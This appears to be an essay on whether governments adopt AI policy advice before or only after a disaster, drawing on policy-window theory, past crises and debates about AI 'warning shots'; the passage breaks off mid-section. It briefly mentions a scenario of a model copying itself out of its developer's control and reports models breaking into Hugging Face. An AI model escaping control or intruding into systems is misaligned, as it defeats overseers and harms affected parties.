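# Will governments act on AI policy advice before harm arrives? Evidence from financial crises and other long-warned risks

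## What it takes for advice to become lasting policy

Researchers, officials and expert bodies regularly recommend ways for governments to handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want developers to tell governments what their most capable models can do. Others want legal protection for employees who report dangers, or tests of models before release. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock, recommends all three. Most such advice concerns harms that have not happened yet, or not on the scale its writers fear, and many of the writers expect governments not to act on it until something goes wrong. That expectation is as much about governments as about AI, so evidence from older dangers, such as bank failures, pandemics and the thinning of the ozone layer, is also relevant.

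### Transformative AI, frontier AI and the timing of rules

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to, or larger than, those of the industrial revolution. The comparison goes back to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed. In 2016 it put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more, and conceded that expecting so large a change within decades was very contentious. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it and tend to think of something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. The definition refers to a change in human well-being and power greater than the Black Death or the two world wars caused. The term is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions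 and finds it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term describes a model's capability relative to other models, so a frontier model need not transform society. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Our mission*, describes the category as a collection that will shift over time, so a model can belong to it one year and drop out the next. Lawmakers have not settled on a name. As the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an American executive order used "dual-use foundation models" while the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the two phrases do not mean the same thing. A legislator who accepts a recommendation about frontier AI therefore still has to decide which models it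 covers.

Governance is proactive when a government puts rules, institutions or spending in place before the harm they are meant to prevent has occurred, and reactive when it adopts them because a harm has occurred. Some measures are both, as when a town responds to a minor flood by building a sea wall high enough for a worse one.

Neither proactive nor reactive governance is better by definition. Winter and Bullock describe a trade-off that scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A government that acts early, on poor information, may stifle useful work or lock in bad rules, while one that acts late may no longer be able to do much. They propose building the capacity to regulate now, including staff, information and legal authority, and deciding later how to use it. They argue that building this capacity takes years, costs mainly public money and places little burden on companies. But setting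 up a new office with trained staff is itself proactive governance, and if the danger is slow to arrive, someone will question whether the office is needed.

### Five stages of uptake

A recommendation has to pass five stages before it becomes lasting policy and can fail at any of them, so it is too coarse to say, as people often do, that a government "followed" or "ignored" advice. In an invented example, an expert panel recommends that developers of frontier AI report every serious safety incident to a government office within three days.

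| Stage | A recommendation passes when | How the panel's recommendation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Heard | people with the power to act on it have read and understood it | The panel publishes in the week of an election, and no minister or legislator opens the report |
| Endorsed | the government, or a body that can act for it, says that it agrees | The minister reads the report, follows the argument, and decides that the duty would drive developers abroad |
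| Enacted | it becomes a law, a binding rule or a line in the budget | The minister promises a bill, and parliament runs out of time before the vote |
| Implemented | officials carry it out and the people it binds comply | The law passes, but the office has two employees and no power to fine, and companies report almost nothing |
| Kept | it still works years later, when attention has moved elsewhere | The office runs well for four years, no disaster occurs, and a new finance minister closes it to save money |

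Counting new laws will not reveal that last kind of failure. In *Pandemic Trust Fund*, Tabarrok (2020) describes emergency hospitals in the United States that lost their funding before anyone had used them. He concludes that political attention to rare dangers is brief, and that a government should use it while it lasts to spend a large sum at once on things that commit it to future benefits, instead of budgeting for them year by year. This is sensible, but spending early does not always protect a program, since the hospitals already existed when their funding was cut.

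The five stages have published forerunners. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) adapted a scale that Knott and Wildavsky had proposed in 1980. Their version has six rungs: researchers pass on their results, practitioners read and understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence a decision, and finally apply them. In 1998 they surveyed social scientists at Canadian universities and received 1,229 usable replies. Each scholar reported how often their research had reached each rung over the previous five years, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to count as reaching it.

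About 29 per cent of the researchers failed at the first rung, rarely or never passing their results to practitioners. This was the largest single loss, and it came before practitioners could reject the results. The next largest came between being understood and being cited, where 170 of 800 dropped out. A third of all the researchers reached the top rung, or nearly half of the 868 who passed results on.

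These figures are not an adoption rate for policy advice, because the scholars were reporting on their own success, "sometimes" is a low bar, and the practitioners included many people outside government. The ladder also ends at application, so it doesn't measure whether anything lasted. The scholars' rating of how receptive their audience was (whether it found the research relevant, credible and well timed) predicted success on each of the first five rungs, while aiming projects at users' needs did not predict success on any of them. This suggests that the audience's receptiveness matters more than the choice of topic, though the link may be inflated because the same people supplied both the ratings and the outcomes.

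In *Critique and complexity*, Brown argues that existing models of how policymakers take up research do not fully account for the complexity of the process. The same objection applies to the five stages. A parliament may enact a much weaker version of what the panel proposed. A minister may cite the panel to justify a decision she had already made, which Landry and colleagues class as symbolic use. In an emergency, a measure may become law with hardly any debate about endorsing it. The scale records how far a recommendation got, but we have to assess separately how much of it was kept and whether the advice caused the decision.

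### Understood and still not followed

Some advice fails because nobody in power has heard or understood it, and a shorter report or a better messenger might fix that. Failures at later stages need other explanations, and two ideas help to distinguish them.

Political responsiveness is how much government policy changes when preferences or evidence change, and whose wishes it follows. For example, if most voters want the three-day reporting duty but the companies do not, a government that drops it is responsive to the companies but not to voters.

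Reform resistance occurs when a policy stays in place even though changing it would bring society a net gain. If the reporting duty would cost companies 10 million a year and spare the public 100 million in damage, keeping the old rules year after year is reform resistance, whatever the reason. It can occur even under a very responsive government, for instance when voters do not want to pay now for safety later. If the duty would cost more than it saved, rejecting it would not be reform resistance.

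*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues that international AI governance has failed so far "not due to a lack of foresight" but because the main players' interests make coordination nearly impossible. The United States and China each put national advantage first, and private investment far exceeds what governments can spend on oversight. This explanation points to resistance, but the paper also points to ignorance, describing the diplomatic channels that would have to negotiate AI agreements as largely unaware of AI's implications. Both can be true, because experts' understanding differs from negotiators'.

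Pandemics are a clearer case of knowledge without action. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, recall that little followed Bill Gates's public warning in 2015 that the world was not ready for the next pandemic. They think this is usual when a warning is credible but its timing and consequences are uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), an economics blog post summarising a journal article, gives different causes for the poor response to COVID-19: short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. If those were the causes, another well-written warning would have changed little.

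### Judging prevention that worked

Anyone judging whether governments heed advice has to look at outcomes, which are misleading because successful prevention is invisible. People blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, but Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) questions how much credit he would have received for avoiding it. The physician Harvey Fineberg listed the invisibility of success among the obstacles to prevention in *The Paradox of Disease Prevention* (2013). He told a medical audience, "We count what occurs, not what does not," The Epidemiology Monitor (2014) reported.

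The "prophet's paradox" is that the more people believe a warning, the less credit the person who gave it receives afterwards. The blog gives the example of a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as warnings of a disaster that never came. It never came partly because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to reduce the chemicals responsible.

An uneventful outcome can also hide wasted spending. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 could be confused with 1900. Governments and companies spent enormous sums in the late 1990s on correcting this Y2K problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that the American effort had cost 100 billion dollars and judged it justified. The economist John Quiggin concluded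 in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money had been wasted.

Quiggin's best evidence is a comparison. Italy's official Y2K body met for the first time in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Nor did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing. The committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered explanations: late starters had repaired more in the last two months than outsiders knew, and they had learned from the countries that went first. Quiggin has a reply to this. If the job really required checking huge numbers of separate devices, borrowed lessons could not have replaced the work, and if they could, Australia should have waited and borrowed them too. (Though somebody has to go first for there to be anything to borrow.)

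The committee and Quiggin were also addressing slightly different questions. The committee was defending a decision based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when projections were that 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into machinery would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested the figure was 0.001 per cent. Quiggin argues that by the middle of 1999 there was a clear case for most organisations to take the cheaper approach of repairing things as they broke, though he accepts that the most critical systems needed vigorous work in advance. The comparison with Italy supports him on cost, but it does not show that doing nothing would have been safe.

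Governments did little to settle the matter. According to Quiggin, Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and published a 17-page report with no attempt to weigh costs against benefits. He thinks incentives also explain the spending. An official who argued for waiting would have been blamed for any breakdown, while one who argued for full repair could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* lists fear of blame among the causes of too little preparation, but in this case it seems to have led to too much.

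Advice that governments rejected is also hard to judge because it may have been bad. The panel's three-day deadline, for example, might bring the office so many trivial reports that it misses the serious ones. People remember a rejected warning for decades if harm follows and forget it if nothing happens, so any collection of famous ignored warnings will consist almost entirely of correct ones. The rate at which a government adopts advice doesn't prove that it is governing well or badly.

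### Four views, and where they part

Four views of what governments do with warnings recur in the debate:

- Governments act only after visible harm, which opens a policy window, a short period in which a proposal that had no chance before can pass.
- Even a disaster will not bring the right response, because governments may fix the wrong thing or lose interest before the fix takes hold.
- Societies act in time more often than people think, and the successes drop out of memory because nothing happened.
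- Waiting is often the better policy, because rules written before anyone understands a technology are likely to be poor ones.

A person can hold more than one of these views, for instance that governments wait for harm and that they are usually right to do so.

Evidence can help with narrower disagreements. One is whether voters reward prevention. If they punish leaders for disasters but don't reward them for avoiding one, a politician who waits is acting rationally. Another is who blocks reform. A shock may overcome opposition from a small group with a lot to lose, but it will do less to move a rival state that still gains by holding out. People also disagree about what crises leave behind, with some expecting a disaster to bring lasting rules and others expecting the rules to weaken as memory fades.

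Governments did act in time on some risks, perhaps because the remedy was cheap or because the danger had a known date, as the millennium bug did. It also matters how much expert advice governments adopt in ordinary years, without a disaster to push them. A high figure would suggest that many advisers are too pessimistic.

The last disagreement is over whether AI follows the pattern of these older cases. Winter and Bullock think its speed sets it apart. They argue that earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, while AI capabilities now advance within months, so a government that waits for clear harm may have no time left to build the institutions it needs. But fast progress could also bring small, visible failures early, while there is still time to learn from them.

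## The view that governments act only after visible harm

Many researchers expect governments to accept strict and costly rules for AI only after a harmful incident or a near miss, as Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026). Their argument is mostly about ministers' incentives. Before an accident, a minister who proposes an expensive rule faces certain opposition from the companies that would pay for it, and the harm it prevents might never have happened anyway. After an accident, the harm is in the news and doing nothing becomes the risky choice. Wilkinson and colleagues add that a crisis forces quicker decisions and weakens veto points, the places in the political process where one actor can stop a proposal. A proposal that has failed for years can therefore pass within weeks of a crisis, even if the argument for it hasn't improved.

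People find it hard to cooperate to prevent a disaster, even when they want to. Mengesha cites experiments in which players share the cost of avoiding a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when the players do not know where the threshold for catastrophe is, because each expects the others to hold back. Nobody knows where the threshold is for AI either, and an accident would at least give governments one fact to agree on.

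### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of how blocked proposals suddenly pass comes from a 1984 book on federal policymaking by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described three separate "streams" of activity that can run in any order. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, he rejected the view that officials notice a problem, then ask for options and pick the best one. The hypothetical panel that wants AI developers to report serious incidents within three days would have to deal with all three streams.

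In the problem stream, officials seriously attend to a few of the hundreds of issues they could worry about. Their choice depends more on events, statistics and persuasive stories than on any objective measure of importance, so the panel's problem may be real and still be a low priority.

In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years. Researchers, legislative staff, budget officials and interest groups circulate drafts and soften them until most of that community can accept them. A proposal survives if it looks workable, fits the community's values, costs a tolerable amount, and stands some chance with the public and elected politicians. The panel might have to exempt small firms, or accept ten days instead of three. Because this work is slow and attention shifts quickly, the proposal has to exist before anyone in power asks for it.

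In the politics stream, people in office gain or lose a motive to act. An election may replace them, the national mood may shift, or interest groups may change sides.

A policy window opens when the streams meet: people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available, and politicians want to adopt it. Somebody usually has to connect the three, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Most windows close unused because attention moves elsewhere. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter in an American textbook, gives gun control as an example. Support for stricter laws can rise by up to 20 per cent after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month.

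Kingdon's model gives only partial support to the claim that governments act *only* after harm, because a change of government can open a window without a disaster. The model is also hard to prove wrong, since an analyst can say that the streams met if a reform passes and that they didn't if it fails. It is therefore more useful for explaining a past decision than for predicting the next one. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles applying the model between 2014 and 2022, but they also report the criticism that researchers use the same words without sharing definitions.

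### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for the push that puts a problem on the agenda, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or something that happened to a policymaker personally. Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in 1997, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms an identifiable place or group, or reveals that such harm could follow, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

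An AI incident that hurt nobody could meet this definition, because an event need only reveal a possible future harm. Writers on AI use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident short of catastrophe that could persuade people that worse may follow. Harm that builds up slowly, such as a steady rise in AI-assisted fraud, would not meet the definition. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 does not fit the classic definition, because it arrived gradually, experts had expected a pandemic, and it was not confined to one place. Slow problems reach the agenda as statistics accumulate, which usually takes longer.

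In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their policy field, and that interest groups then often tried to widen or contain the issue. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is the textbook example of a disaster leading to new legislation. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil pollution, but after the spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed the rules on preventing and responding to spills.

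But Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which events will have this effect. DeLeo and colleagues note that American school shootings draw enormous attention but do not often change policy, because the issue is bitterly contested and each side uses the attention to promote its own explanation. They also cite research suggesting that windows for policy change open as experience of a problem accumulates, and rarely after a single event. If that holds for AI, the first serious incident may have much less effect on policy than a later one.

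An event also has more influence when officials can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, because they can then support reform without admitting fault. They lose that excuse if a warning was well publicised, so the advisers who gave it may be surprised by how defensive some officials are after the disaster.

### Why Chatham House is planning for a crisis

In their March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues apply this reasoning to the deadlock over binding international AI rules, though they accept that countries can coordinate in narrow fields. The United States can regulate its own AI companies whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would show outsiders its developers' training methods or confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Smaller powers want access to American or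 Chinese technology and worry that strict rules would slow their growth.

They also compare public spending on oversight with private investment. The European Union set aside 1 billion euros to implement and enforce its AI Act, while a December 2025 estimate put the largest cloud companies' 2026 capital spending at 527 billion dollars. This comparison is a little unfair, since a regulator doesn't need as much money as the companies it oversees. Their more serious point is that regulators depend on developers for information about what the models can do, so governments may not even agree on the facts.

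A crisis can remove some of these obstacles for a while, and Wilkinson and colleagues think that four factors decide what comes of it:

- Framing. People have to see the incident as a shared threat and not as one firm's or one country's mistake. British ministers presented COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use resources that were otherwise unavailable.
- Legitimate authority. Power gathers in a few hands during a crisis. If others accept those people's right to decide, they can act quickly, and if not, the response stalls.
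- Existing pathways. Decisions need a legal mandate, an emergency procedure or an international forum to pass through. Crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them.
- Aligned incentives. Enough of the important players must still gain from the reform once the fear has gone, or they will undo it.

Wilkinson and colleagues' best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08, which hit all the major economies at once, when central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already in place. The factors are plausible, but Wilkinson and colleagues drew them largely from the same few cases they use as illustrations and have not tested them on a wider set of crises.

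### Chernobyl and WannaCry

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, governments could already negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had published guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on helping other countries after a nuclear accident and on exchanging information when radiation crosses a border, but no country had to follow them. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, Cold War tensions had blocked binding rules.

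Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other covers requests for help. The disaster gave governments a motive to act, but much of the content had already been written. Both conventions deal with what happens after an accident, which was easier to agree on than the safety of the power plants themselves. Even after a disaster this visible, governments did not adopt a binding convention on plant safety until 1994.

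In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. The attack disrupted over a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS), and cost the NHS 92 million pounds. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

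Britain had recently set up its National Cyber Security Centre, whose expertise gave it the standing to coordinate the response to WannaCry. Afterwards the government centralised its handling of cyber crises and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. Little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no international body had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. They credit the attack with making it clearer that states should not attack hospitals and other critical infrastructure. But a United Nations expert group had already developed norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace by 2015, so WannaCry at most strengthened an existing idea. The case is much better evidence that visible harm prompts national reform than that it leads to a treaty.

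### Policies kept on the shelf

In both cases, preparation shaped what governments could do quickly. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm, urges AI safety advocates to prepare off-the-shelf policies, which are measures drafted in advance so that a government can adopt them quickly in a crisis. It gives the American bank rescue of 2008 as an example. According to the post, Congress passed the Troubled Asset Relief Program within days, with terms based largely on a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis.

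In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a contingency memo known as "Break the Glass". Its main option was for the government to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. The Treasury's three-page bill was a separate document, proposed in September after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed. The House of Representatives voted down a much longer version before Congress passed the rescue in early October. The Treasury then began by buying shares in banks, which the memo had listed as an alternative. The memo gave officials a starting point and a set of options, but it did not determine the terms of the law or how the Treasury used the money.

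gabsherm's other example is less comfortable for anyone who hopes that a crisis will bring good policy. Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for enough political support became the backbone of the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of the act reached well beyond terrorism. Section 213 lets investigators search a property and tell the owner later, and it covers any federal crime.

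Kingdon's model predicts this. People often develop a proposal for one purpose and attach it to whichever problem is getting attention, so a policy window favours measures that are ready, whether or not they are good or have much to do with the event. After an AI disaster, companies that want to hobble a competitor may have a draft ready too. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. He also admits that the laws in these examples, and a cyber-reporting law that drew on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's advice, grew out of relationships inside government. An outside researcher is therefore at some disadvantage, even with an excellent draft.

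Policies drafted in advance can also be useful without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an American-led draft to amend the Montreal Protocol to cover hydrofluorocarbons, a family of gases used in cooling. The text was ready years before enough governments agreed, in 2016, to adopt it as the Kigali Amendment. Wilkinson and colleagues offer the draft as a model for crisis planning, but in their own account political alignment made its adoption possible, without a catastrophe.

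### What advisers would do while they wait

For advisers who accept this view, the work before a crisis is fairly concrete:

- Draft the texts now. Wilkinson and colleagues want treaty drafts that settle scope, main duties and wording in advance, come in separable parts to fit different crises, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends blueprints for regulation that has no chance today.
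- Fix trigger conditions, so that officials need not argue in the middle of an emergency about whether it is one. Crossing a defined line would let a government demand data quickly or restrict a system's operation for a time, subject to the courts.
- Give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in responding to crises, with money and staff close to the people who decide.
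- Get to know legislative staff early, and keep proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation. This is gabsherm's advice.

Trigger laws and crisis mandates are themselves proactive governance, so if this view is right, governments will put them off too. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that drafting a text commits governments to little, because they can leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until later. Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks governments have their own reasons to prepare, since an AI-assisted attack on power or water supplies would be expensive whatever they believe about more extreme risks. These answers are reasonable for drafts and exercises but weaker for emergency powers over companies, which would meet much the same opposition as ordinary regulation.

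Mengesha finds the same lack of preparation among AI developers. Their frontier AI safety policies state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards those capabilities would require. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Everyone would benefit from such coordination, but the firms that slowed down or kept spare capacity would bear the cost, so firms invest too little in it.

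The proposed remedy is a public registry of responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, for example a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

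Mengesha admits that firms might file impressive plans they could not carry out, creating a false sense of security. The registry is a tentative, untested proposal, though a basic version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha also rejects leaving institution-building until after an incident, writing that waiting for focusing events "is not a coordination strategy that anyone should choose". Nuclear and health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of practice, but Mengesha doubts that AI will allow the same, because its harms could be severe and response times shorter.

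## The view that even a disaster will not bring the right response

Drafting policies for a crisis only makes sense if a crisis will make governments want them. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares argued that it probably won't, based on how governments behaved after COVID-19. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Some expect governments to do very little after an AI disaster, and some expect them to respond forcefully to the wrong problem.

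### COVID-19 as a practice run

In early 2021 Soares advised people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of doing good, to push governments towards sensible policy on biological risks. He saw this as a practice run for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus deadlier or more contagious in order to study it. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed, and he reasoned roughly as follows:

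1. COVID-19 cost tens of millions of lives and trillions of dollars, so it was a very loud warning about what a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory could do.
2. Governments did not ban the riskiest research afterwards, and they went on funding some of it.
3. AI is a much harder case. A handful of researchers want to do gain-of-function work, mostly with public money, while whole industries want AI to advance quickly, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.
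4. A warning shot from AI is therefore unlikely, by itself, to make governments act sensibly.

Soares challenges people whose plans need government help and who expect a warning shot to bring it. He asks them to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential in 2041 than they were in 2021. He does not say that governments can never help.

The first step is uncertain because nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book If Anyone Builds It, that this should not matter, because even a remote chance that careless research had killed millions should have been enough to ban work with so little benefit. That is reasonable if the benefit is that small. But politicians rarely punish anyone over a remote chance. Most people took COVID-19 as a warning about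 disease, so it is a poor guide to how they would react to a disaster with a known culprit.

On the second step, Soares wrote that "valiant effort" had achieved approximately nothing. Several readers asked what the effort had been, and one who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain said the policy had been easy to influence. Another noted that campaigners in other fields allow six to ten years for a significant law, while Soares was judging after less than two. Governments had indeed left most of the research alone, but it is less clear that anyone had pressed them hard to restrict it. In August 2025 If Anyone Builds It still described the research as largely unfettered worldwide, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

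The third step is the strongest. Some readers replied that officials take AI more seriously than pandemics because they see it as a national security issue, and that governments already know how to subsidise chips or impose sanctions on a rival. This is true, but those measures serve the same pursuit of national advantage that Wilkinson and colleagues blame for the deadlock over AI agreements.

The remaining step in the argument is to generalize from one pandemic to AI. A government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so a single failure proves little. One defender of Soares answered that AI would require governments to perform better than they ever have, and that COVID-19 was the best available chance to see whether outside advisers could bring that about. This reply makes the argument more consistent but the pandemic less important to it, because anyone who already believes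 that AI demands unprecedented competence will be pessimistic regardless of COVID-19. Those who think more modest measures would be enough have less reason for pessimism.

### Dangerous technologies that governments did restrict

Other readers offered counterexamples. Few states have built nuclear weapons, although states have far more incentive to own them than to run gain-of-function experiments. Governments also agreed to ban chemical weapons and destroyed most of the world's stocks under verification.

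Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons and banning chemical weapons were both easier than they first appear. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and each protected smaller states that could not easily defy it. Chemical weapons had failed to break the stalemate of the First World War and had lost most of their value in wars between major powers, so those powers gave up little by banning them. One reader remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

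A great many people want AI. Nuclear bombs, by contrast, did not produce "streams of gold" for their owners, as Yudkowsky pointed out. He accepted one useful similarity, that a few powers might control the supply of advanced chips, much as a few once controlled uranium enrichment technology. But AI also depends on software, which could keep getting more efficient, so that developers need fewer chips.

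These examples show that governments can restrict a dangerous technology when the most powerful states gain from the restriction, but they are weaker evidence that a disaster would change what those states want.

### When there is a company to blame

Another post from 2022, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, takes the opposite side from Soares. Its main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Nobody could show that the accident had killed a single person, yet according to the post it allowed anti-nuclear activists to win regulation so heavy that new American plants stopped making economic sense. (Utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, so the accident cannot be the whole explanation.)

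On this account, COVID-19 is different because a pandemic looks like an act of nature, whereas a reactor accident can be blamed on the reactor's owner. If the press could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company, politicians would compete to condemn it. The resulting restrictions might range from something as mild as the approval process for new drugs to something as severe as the licensing of nuclear plants.

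This is a good objection to using COVID-19 as the only test, but it implies that the response would be severe, not necessarily that it would be good. The post also compares an AI disaster with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States created a new security department, expanded its intelligence agencies and fought "a war in the wrong country". Its author agreed in the comments that even if civilisation tried to control advanced AI, it would probably fail to handle the problem reasonably, and Soares could accept most of that.

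In the comments, Rob Bensinger, another MIRI writer, thought the title too confident, because a warning shot might speed up AI development as easily as slow it. He expected a warning shot to save only a society already close to handling the problem well. Another commenter observed that governments regulated civilian nuclear power but largely left nuclear weapons alone. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on the public buying powerful chips while the big laboratories carried on.

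If Anyone Builds It draws a slightly more hopeful lesson from the September 11 attacks. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, and they used the attacks as an excuse even though Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians might similarly use a minor AI catastrophe to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but only if people in several governments were ready beforehand.

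### Eight criteria for a useful warning shot

In 2026 supporters of a halt to frontier AI development proposed a framework for judging which events might lead governments to act effectively. It has eight criteria:

| Criterion | What the event needs |
|---|---|
| Likely | It is plausible, given what people know now |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
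| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to experience it as a single moment |
| Unexpected | It falls well outside what its audience thought plausible |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development and does not make them want more |
| Response available | Somebody well placed has a workable policy ready |

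The writers leave out the last criterion when they assess particular events, because it depends on how well advisers have prepared.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people probably could not attribute it clearly to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and even about where the 1918 influenza began, and tracing a pathogen to a conversation with an AI model would be harder. The company running the model might have deleted its records or might hide them. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. The pandemic might not produce a backlash against AI either, because doctors would be using AI to fight it. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while development continued.

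Most military uses of AI are unlikely to provoke a backlash. The American military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to process surveillance data and select targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Much of this work is secret and all of it has been gradual, so there has been no moment of alarm. A country whose forces benefit from AI has little reason to turn against it, and if a rival caught up, most officials would want to go faster. Armed robots are more frightening to watch, but Ukraine's general staff credits robotic platforms with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, and people who hear that may want their own army to buy some. If police used such machines against a crowd, the public might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies that developed the AI.

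An attack on infrastructure comes closer to meeting the criteria. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline, and drivers queued for petrol. The attack did no physical damage, yet it made a much greater impression than a more sophisticated one that had cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015. According to the framework, AI will almost certainly play a part in future attacks, and investigators will often be able to tell, but the attacks probably won't surprise anyone because people have expected them for years and may get used to them.

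They also expect companies to argue that AI-assisted defence is the solution to AI-assisted attacks. Something like this happened after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An industry alliance formed in response, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as mostly a lobbying effort to present open-source models as safety tools. If a foreign government were behind an attack, the public would probably direct its anger at that government. The writers accept that people might eventually stop believing in the promise of AI-assisted defence if the disruption continued.

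The criteria are useful for thinking through a scenario, but as a set they are probably too strict. The more likely an event is, the less it will surprise people, so an event that meets the "likely" criterion is less able to meet the "unexpected" one. The backlash criterion also makes sense only if the right response is to restrain AI development as a whole. Someone who wants developers to report serious incidents doesn't need the public to turn against AI. The Exxon Valdez spill led to stricter rules without turning people against shipping oil in general. The criteria have been applied to possible AI events but not tested on a set of past disasters, so nobody knows how many disasters that led to successful reforms would have failed to meet them.

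### Why the first shock may be the wrong one

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks advisers of every kind, including those who mainly fear overregulation, rely too much on a future shock. He opens *Against Wake-Up Calls* with the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along its German border in the 1930s. The French had noticed the danger and spent heavily to guard against it, but in 1940 the German army went around the line through the Ardennes.

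One of Leicht's objections is that near misses do not sway the public. If a test catches an unreliable model before release, or a suspicious supplier refuses an AI agent's order for a pathogen, the event is unlikely to make national news. Leicht expects safeguards to stop most amateurs, so the first attack to succeed might come from a determined group and be very large, with no series of smaller accidents before it. Three Mile Island greatly affected public opinion without a confirmed death, but it is only a partial counterexample because the reactor's failure was visible to the public, unlike a cancelled order.

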